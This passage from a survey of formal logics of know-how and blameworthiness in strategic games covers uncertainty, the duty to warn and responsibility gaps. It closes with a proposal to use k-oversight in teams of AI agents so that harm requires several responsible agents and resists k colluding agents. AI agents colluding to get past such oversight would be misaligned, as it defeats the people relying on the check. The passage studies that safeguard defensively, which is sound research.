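Since the empty coalition does nothing, H_B^∅ φ means that B knows φ is unavoidable, that is, true in every possible next state. According to the axiom, if A knows that B knows this, then A knows it too. The axiom holds because, if A knows that B knows φ is unavoidable, then B knows this in every state that A cannot distinguish from the actual one. Whatever B knows in a state is true there, so φ is unavoidable in all of these states, and A therefore knows that it is unavoidable.

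T6 shows why the axiom is limited to the empty coalition. The corresponding principle for the acting coalition {b, c} fails there, because K_a H_{b,c} p is true and H_a^{b,c} p is false. The empty coalition has only one strategy, so A cannot be unsure which strategy B has in mind. The completeness proof again uses pairs of sets in harmony, with this axiom and Cooperation together replacing the original system's Epistemic Determinicity.

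### Knowing what others will do

Car *c* knows what *a* and *b* could do to avoid a collision, but not whether they will do it. Sierra Miranda and Studer study knowledge of the strategies that agents actually follow. A state in their model consists of a history, a strategy for each agent and an "information perspective", which is a set of sequences of agents. If the set contains ab, *a* knows *b*'s strategy, and if it contains abc, *a* knows that *b* knows *c*'s strategy.

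They apply the model to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players must play cards in ascending order and can give only a few hints. In a simplified example, player *a* sees that *b* has a 1 and *c* has a 2. If *a* tells *b* about the 1, *b* will play it. Telling *c* about the 2 is better, because one hint can then lead to two correct plays if *b* works out that she has a 1.

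Whether *b* can do so depends on what she knows about *a*'s strategy. Suppose *a*'s strategy is to tell *b* if *b* has no 1, and otherwise to give the hint to *c*. If *b* knows this, the hint to *c* reveals her own card to her; otherwise she learns nothing about it. *a* can rely on the move only if *a* knows that *b* knows the strategy. Knowing only which strategies are available to *a* would not help *b*, since she has to interpret a move that *a* has actually made.

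In this model, negative introspection fails, because an agent who has no information about another's strategy still considers it possible that she has such information. This is strange, because people can usually tell whether they know somebody's plan. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that negative introspection returns if all strategies are common knowledge. They also prove that a computer can check whether a formula is true in a given state if the formula does not mention common knowledge. It is an open question whether a computer can do this for formulas that do.

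Naumov and Yuan (2019), in *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, fall between these two approaches. Their formula [C]_B φ means that C knows how to achieve φ once it learns what the members of B are about to do. For every possible move of B, C must have a response that works in all states C cannot distinguish from the current one. The response may vary with B's move, whereas H_C φ requires one strategy that works against all moves.

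In their example, a British convoy has three possible routes, and a German submarine is waiting on one of them. Russian mines block route 1, but neither the British nor the Germans know which route is mined. If the British find out that the submarine is on route 2, they cannot choose safely between routes 1 and 3. The formula [British]_{Germans} ("the convoy is safe") is therefore false. The Russians know where the mines are, so the British and the Russians together know how to save the convoy once they learn the submarine's route.

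### Imprecise measurements

In all these systems, an agent either can or cannot distinguish two states. *Knowing-How under Uncertainty* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) instead uses a distance function δ_a between states for each agent *a*. The distance is symmetric, is zero only between a state and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality. If the distance between two states is infinite, the agent can always tell them apart.

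The system covers single agents only. For any real number c ≥ 0:

- w ⊩ K_a^c φ exactly when v ⊩ φ for every state v with δ_a(w, v) ≤ c.
- w ⊩ H_a^c φ exactly when *a* has an action that guarantees φ from every state v with δ_a(w, v) ≤ c.

A smaller c means more precise information. If c is zero, the agent's information is perfect, and H_a^0 φ means that she has a strategy in the actual state. The earlier definitions of K and H for single agents are also a special case, in which indistinguishable states are at distance 1, all other pairs are at infinite distance, and c is 1.

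Suppose a self-driving truck approaches an intersection and detects a car that is not going to stop. The truck will avoid a collision by accelerating if the car's speed is at most 58 mph, and by braking if it is at least 56 mph. The table shows what the truck knows at different levels of precision when the car is travelling at 55 mph, except in the last row, where the car is travelling at 56.5 mph.

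| True speed | Precision | Possible speeds | Accelerating always works | Braking always works | Truck knows how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | ±2 | 53 to 57 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55 | ±3 | 52 to 58 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55 | ±6 | 49 to 61 | No | No | No |
| 56.5 | ±2 | 54.5 to 58.5 | No | No | No |

At 55 mph, the truck needs a precision of ±3 or better. Otherwise it cannot rule out speeds above 58 mph, at which accelerating fails, and braking fails at 55 mph itself. The most difficult speed is 57 mph, where the truck needs a precision of ±1. A radar with that precision is good enough at any speed, because the range of speeds it leaves open is no wider than the range in which both strategies work.

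The definition treats all speeds within the radar's range alike. With a precision of ±3.1, the truck does not count as knowing how to avoid the collision, although accelerating would fail only at speeds between 58 and 58.1. A driver would probably accelerate, and a theory based on probabilities could explain why.

The main axiom for know-how is a new version of strategic positive introspection:

H^{c+d} φ → K^c H^d φ.

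At 55 mph, H^3 ("no collision") is true. With c = 1 and d = 2, the axiom implies K^1 H^2 ("no collision"), which means that a precision of ±2 would be enough at every speed from 54 to 56. At 56, for example, the possible speeds would be 54 to 58, which are all within 3 of 55. In general, if a state is within c of the actual state, then by the triangle inequality every state within d of it is within c + d of the actual state, so an action that works everywhere within c + d works in all of them.

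The plain version, H^c φ → K^c H^c φ, is false. At 55 mph, the truck knows how to avoid the collision with a precision of ±2 mph, but it cannot rule out a speed of 56.5 mph, at which it would not know how. It therefore knows how to avoid the collision without knowing that it does. To know this as well, it needs a margin of safety. The limit at 55 mph is ±3, which leaves a margin of 1 mph, so the truck would have to measure the speed to within 1 mph to know that a precision of ±2 is enough.

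Naumov and Tao prove that their axioms are strongly complete for the class of all such systems, including those with infinite distances. As in the original completeness proof, they need extra copies of states. If H^c φ is false in w, then every action must fail to guarantee φ from some state within c of w. In the model they construct, each action has a range, the set of all states within some distance of a central state. They place two "twin" copies of w on different branches of a tree, each at distance c from w. An action whose range includes both twins also includes every state within c of w in its range. The agent then knows in w how to achieve that action's goal, so the goal cannot imply φ. If the range does not include both twins, the action fails to guarantee φ from one of them.

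If all distances have to be finite, the axioms are only weakly complete, meaning that any single formula true in all systems with finite distances can be derived. To prove this, Naumov and Tao take a system in which an underivable formula is false, choose a number t larger than any in the formula, and reduce all distances above t to t. The formula is still false because the changed distances are still larger than every number in it.

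This does not work for an infinite set of assumptions, which may contain arbitrarily large numbers. Naumov and Tao's counterexample is the set K^1 p, K^2 p, K^3 p and so on. If all distances are finite, every state is within some whole number n of the actual one, so the assumptions make p true everywhere and H^c p follows. If infinite distances are allowed, p may be false in a state infinitely far away, and the next step may lead there whatever the agent does. Then all the assumptions are true and H^c p is false, so no proof system that is sound for infinite distances can derive H^c p from them.

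Restricting the proof system to finite distances would not help as long as each proof uses only finitely many assumptions. If the largest number appearing in those assumptions is n, they do not rule out a next state at distance n + 1 where p is false.

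## Blame as having known how to prevent an outcome

H_C φ concerns what a coalition can still do. People ask a similar question about the past when they ask whether anyone knew how to prevent an accident. Naumov and Tao based their definition of blame on this second question.

*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) formalizes what is now known as the principle of alternative possibilities. As the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated it in 1969, a person is morally responsible for an act "only if he could have done otherwise". The paper defines a coalition C as blameable for φ if φ is true and C had a strategy to prevent it. In its example, a four-year-old boy in California accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin with a gun that their grandfather had failed to lock away. Hiding the gun would have guaranteed that the girl lived, whereas if he left it exposed, she could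 have lived or died. The grandfather is therefore blameable for her death, although nothing he did made it certain.

Frankfurt's principle makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, while Naumov and Tao's definition makes it sufficient as well. They also interpret "could have done otherwise" as having a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

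### The truck without brakes

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* presents a case that this definition gets wrong. A truck should give way to a car at an intersection, but its brakes have failed. The driver of the car sees the truck's flashing lights and realises that it is not going to stop. She can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by speeding up, but which of these works depends on the truck's speed, which she does not know. The game has four possible plays, one for each combination of the truck's speed and the car's action:

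| Truck's speed | If the car slows down | If the car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| High | They miss each other | They collide |
| Low | They collide | They miss each other |

Suppose the truck is moving slowly, the driver slows down, and the vehicles collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, so she is blameable under the 2018 definition. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would agree. In the terms of the US Model Penal Code, there is a guilty act but no guilty mind. The driver is in the same position as the agent at the fork in the road.

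A self-driving car in her place would receive the truck's exact speed by radio. It would know that speeding up will work, so it would be blameable if it slowed down.

In the revised definition, a play is a triple (α, δ, ω), where α is the initial state, δ gives the actions of all agents, and ω is the outcome. Formulas are true or false at plays, because blame depends on both the situation beforehand and what happened. (α, δ, ω) ⊩ B_C φ exactly when:

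- (α, δ, ω) ⊩ φ, and
- there is a strategy s of C such that φ is false in every play (α′, δ′, ω′) where α ∼C α′ and the members of C follow s.

The second condition is the know-how condition for ¬φ, so B_C φ means that φ happened and C knew how to achieve ¬φ. The human driver did not know how to avoid the collision, since each of her two actions fails in one of the states, but the self-driving car did, because it could rule out a high speed.

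Only a priori knowledge counts, meaning what C knew before anyone acted. The driver may work out from the wreck that she should have sped up, but this does not make her blameable. C also does not need to know that φ happened. A murderer is to blame for a death even if he never learns that the victim died.

### The axioms for blame

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* gives a sound and complete logic for K and B, where K also stands for a priori knowledge. Several of its axioms are counterparts of the know-how axioms, because preventing φ is the same as achieving ¬φ. The counterpart of Cooperation is Joint Responsibility, in which K̄_C φ means that C cannot rule out φ:

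K̄_C B_C φ ∧ K̄_D B_D ψ → (φ ∨ ψ → B_{C∪D}(φ ∨ ψ)), if C ∩ D = ∅.

If C knows how to prevent φ and D knows how to prevent ψ, then together they know how to prevent both, so they are jointly blameable if either happens. The axiom assumes only that C cannot rule out being blameable for φ and D cannot rule out being blameable for ψ. This is enough because C has the same know-how in all the initial states it cannot tell apart, so if it is blameable for φ in some play it considers possible, it knows how to prevent φ in the actual situation.

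An example in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), adapted from Joseph Halpern, illustrates the Joint Responsibility axiom. Factories A and B each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. They decide simultaneously whether to dump it. Each can prevent its own dumping, but neither can save the fish alone, because the other may dump. By the axiom, A and B together are blameable if the fish die, even if only A dumps. In that case, B belongs to a blameable coalition although it did nothing wrong, and A alone is not blameable for the dead fish.

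The counterpart of introspection is Knowledge of Fairness:

B_C φ → K_C(φ → B_C φ).

The simpler formula B_C φ → K_C B_C φ is not valid, because a coalition that knows how to prevent φ cannot know in advance that φ will happen. It can know only that it will be blameable if φ happens. In the 2018 logic, which has no knowledge modality, a coalition that is blameable for φ in one play is blameable in every play where φ is true. With imperfect information, this holds only for the plays that C considers possible, since C may not know how to prevent φ in the others.

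None to Blame, ¬B_∅ φ, holds because the empty coalition follows its only strategy in every play. If that strategy were enough to prevent φ, φ would not have happened.

Blame for Known Cause is the formula K_C(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)). If C knows that φ implies ψ, then any strategy that is sure to prevent ψ also prevents φ. Despite the formula's name, φ need not cause ψ. "The vehicles collided in the rain" implies "the vehicles collided", so a self-driving car that is blameable for a collision on a rainy day is also blameable for the vehicles colliding in the rain, although it cannot control the weather.

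The logic also has the axiom that nobody is blameable for a tautology. Together with Blame for Known Cause, this axiom implies K_C φ → ¬B_C φ, so a coalition is never blameable for something it knew was bound to happen.

### Objections to the definition

If C is blameable for φ, so is every larger coalition that includes C. A self-driving car and a pedestrian on the other side of town are therefore jointly blameable for the car's collision. Naumov and Tao defend this by appealing to ordinary usage, in which a headline may blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial likes it. Cao and Naumov (2019) give the same defence in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, with beer, paper napkins and motorcycles as examples.

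This is a weak reply, because such headlines generalise loosely and a millennial who likes cheese could fairly object to them. A stricter definition is better, under which C is blameable only if no smaller coalition within C is. This excludes the pedestrian but not the innocent factory B, because even when only A dumps, the smallest coalition that could have guaranteed the fish's survival is A and B together.

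Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if necessary. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems fully responsible for it. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, he is not blameable, because he has no strategy that prevents the act whatever Black does.

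Naumov and Tao mention another limitation, coercion, which causes the opposite problem. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint could have refused and knew how to, so she is blameable for the loss. One remedy is to consider the sacrifice that prevention would have required. Cao and Naumov write B_C^s φ if φ is true and C could have prevented it with a sacrifice of at most s. They discuss a two-year-old girl who was run over by a van in Foshan, China. Eighteen people walked past before someone helped her, and she later died. If helping her in time would have meant paying a medical bill of 1,000 yuan, an early passer-by is blameable for s = 1,000 but not for any smaller s. The degree of blame is lower when prevention requires a greater sacrifice. This logic does not require the coalition to know how to prevent the outcome.

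Another difficulty is ignorance that is the agent's own fault. Suppose the driver could have learned the truck's speed from her radio but had left it off. She still did not know how to avoid the collision, so she is not blameable under Naumov and Tao's definition, which covers only what she knew. The law is often stricter. As Naumov and Tao noted in 2018, the Model Penal Code distinguishes types of responsibility by what a person knew or should have known.

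### Making an outcome unavoidable

On a rival view, agents are responsible for an outcome if their actions made it unavoidable. Ming Xu formalised this view in 1998, and Jan Broersen, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard extended it to coalitions in 2009. Xu's version also requires that the outcome was not inevitable from the start, but neither version requires that the agents could have prevented it.

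*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the difference with clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse at the same time, each refusal is enough to guarantee the execution, but neither party could have prevented it alone. The reverse happens if two factories have only 10 kg of pollutant each and both dump it. Each factory could have saved the fish, but neither alone made the fish's death unavoidable.

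*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example that neither view covers, in which three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat and all vote to kill it. The table applies both views to individual agents.

| Agent | Could have prevented the outcome | Knew how | Made it unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who slows down when the truck's speed is low | Yes | No | Yes |
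| Either factory, when both dump 10 kg | Yes | Yes | No |
| The board or the governor, when both refuse at once | No | No | Yes |
| Any of the three voters | No | No | No |

The rival view can excuse the driver only by adding a knowledge condition of its own. For the voters, Mohsen and Naumov describe "best-effort" responsibility. Under it, each voter is responsible because voting to spare the cat could only have improved its chances.

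### The duty to warn

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in Berkeley. Less than two months earlier, he had told a psychiatrist at the University of California that he intended to murder her. Her parents sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists who recognise such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for instance by warning them.

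In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) analyse the case by applying second-order know-how to blame. B_C^D φ means that φ is true and C knew how D could have prevented it. The formal definition is the same as for B_C φ, except that s is a strategy of D. In their model, the danger is greatest in either October or November, and the parents can take Tatiana on holiday in one of these months. The parents do not know which month is the dangerous one, so they are not blameable for her death. The university knows that it is October, so B_university^parents ("Tatiana is killed") is true.

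Naumov and Tao again prove soundness and completeness. In this version of Joint Responsibility, only the acting coalitions have to be disjoint.

B_C^D is too broad to define a duty to warn. In the same model, Poddar could have prevented the death in either month by not attacking, so B_C^Poddar ("Tatiana is killed") is true for every coalition C, although nobody had a duty to tell him this. Naumov and Tao suggest four ways of restricting C to a minimal coalition. The simplest requires that no smaller coalition within C knew how D could have prevented the outcome. This removes the university's supposed duty towards Poddar but keeps its duty towards the parents, which depends on knowing the month.

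The formula also does not take into account whether C warned D. If the university had told the parents and they had ignored the warning, B_university^parents would still be true. The formula does not cover negligence either, although the court's ruling extends to dangers that a therapist "should determine" by the standards of the profession.

### Responsibility gaps

When two factories have 20 kg each and decide simultaneously, the fish can die without either factory being individually blameable. This is a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study such gaps in multi-step procedures that end in "yes" or "no". An agent is responsible for the result if, at some point, she had a strategy to guarantee the opposite result.

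They prove that, with perfect information, a procedure has no gap exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent can force either result. For example, a dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee is responsible even for what the committee decides. The theorem does not extend to procedures with three possible results.

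With imperfect information, responsibility still requires knowing how to prevent the result. If Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one, he is not responsible for losing, because he could not tell which was which. The procedures without a gap now lie strictly between two classes:

- In the smaller class, every course of events includes a point at which some agent knows how to force either result. This is sufficient to avoid a gap but not necessary.
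- In the larger class, every course of events includes a point at which some agent knows how to force one result and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing what it is. This is necessary but not sufficient.

Allowing several steps also helps to model negligence. If the driver can first switch on the radio and then choose her speed, she knows from the start how to avoid the collision. She is therefore responsible if she leaves the radio off and crashes.

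The other recent papers define responsibility in terms of whether an agent had a strategy, and do not mention whether she knew it. In both papers by Jiang and Naumov, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and sees all earlier moves. She is responsible for violating a rule if, given those moves, she had an action that would have guaranteed compliance. This still fits the earlier definition, because an agent who sees all earlier moves knows exactly what situation she is in, so any strategy that works there also counts as one she knows.

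A responsibility gap can be smaller when agents act one after another. If factory B decides after A and sees that A has not dumped, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. A gap remains if A dumps, because neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish survived.

In their article on responsibility gaps and diffusion, Jiang and Naumov examine how hard it is to check a procedure whose rule is a logical formula. They use the classes Π₂, Π₃ and so on, which rank problems by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate in them. Checking that there is no gap is Π₃-complete. Checking that there is no diffusion, meaning that two agents are never responsible at once, is Π₂-complete. Surprisingly, checking both conditions together is also only Π₂-complete.

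*Higher-Order Responsibility* deals with the gaps that remain. If A dumps, nobody is responsible for the dead fish, but A could have ensured that somebody would be, because B would have been responsible for any deaths if A had not dumped. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. The idea that one agent can be responsible for another's responsibility comes from Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023).

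Jiang and Naumov prove that, with n agents, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. If the last agent could still have complied, she is responsible for any violation, so whether an outcome belongs to the gap depends only on the earlier agents' moves. Each higher order removes the dependence on one more agent, so after n orders the gap contains either every outcome or none, and it cannot contain acceptable ones. Checking whether the first d orders are enough is Π_{2d+1}-complete.

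Higher-order responsibility can single out an individual where the coalition definition does not. Suppose three factories with 20 kg each act in the order A, B, C, and only A holds back. B and C form the smallest coalition that could still have saved the fish, but only B is second-order responsible. However, B alone could not have guaranteed that the fish survived, only that somebody would be responsible if they died.

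Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion of responsibility as a defect because agents who share responsibility can blame each other, but Mohsen and Naumov regard it as a safeguard because each responsible agent could have stopped the harm alone. They say a procedure has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, then some division among only k agents does too. A polynomial-time algorithm finds such a division or shows that none exists. It works on an explicit map of all positions in the procedure, and this map can be far larger than the formulas Jiang and Naumov consider.

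The construction gives every position a rank, with harmful outcomes at rank 0. A move can lower the rank by at most one, and every decision includes a move that does not lower it. Agent 1 controls the positions of rank 1, agent 2 those of rank 2, and so on up to k. If the procedure starts at rank k or higher, harm can occur only if every agent makes a move that lowers the rank when it could have made one that did not.

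Mohsen and Naumov propose this as a design for teams of AI agents, in which (k + 1)-oversight would protect against k colluding agents. Their definition of responsibility has no knowledge condition, and they assume that agents following their strategies can see the current position. An agent that could not tell which of its moves lowers the rank would have a way to prevent the harm but would not know what it was, like the driver facing the truck without brakes.
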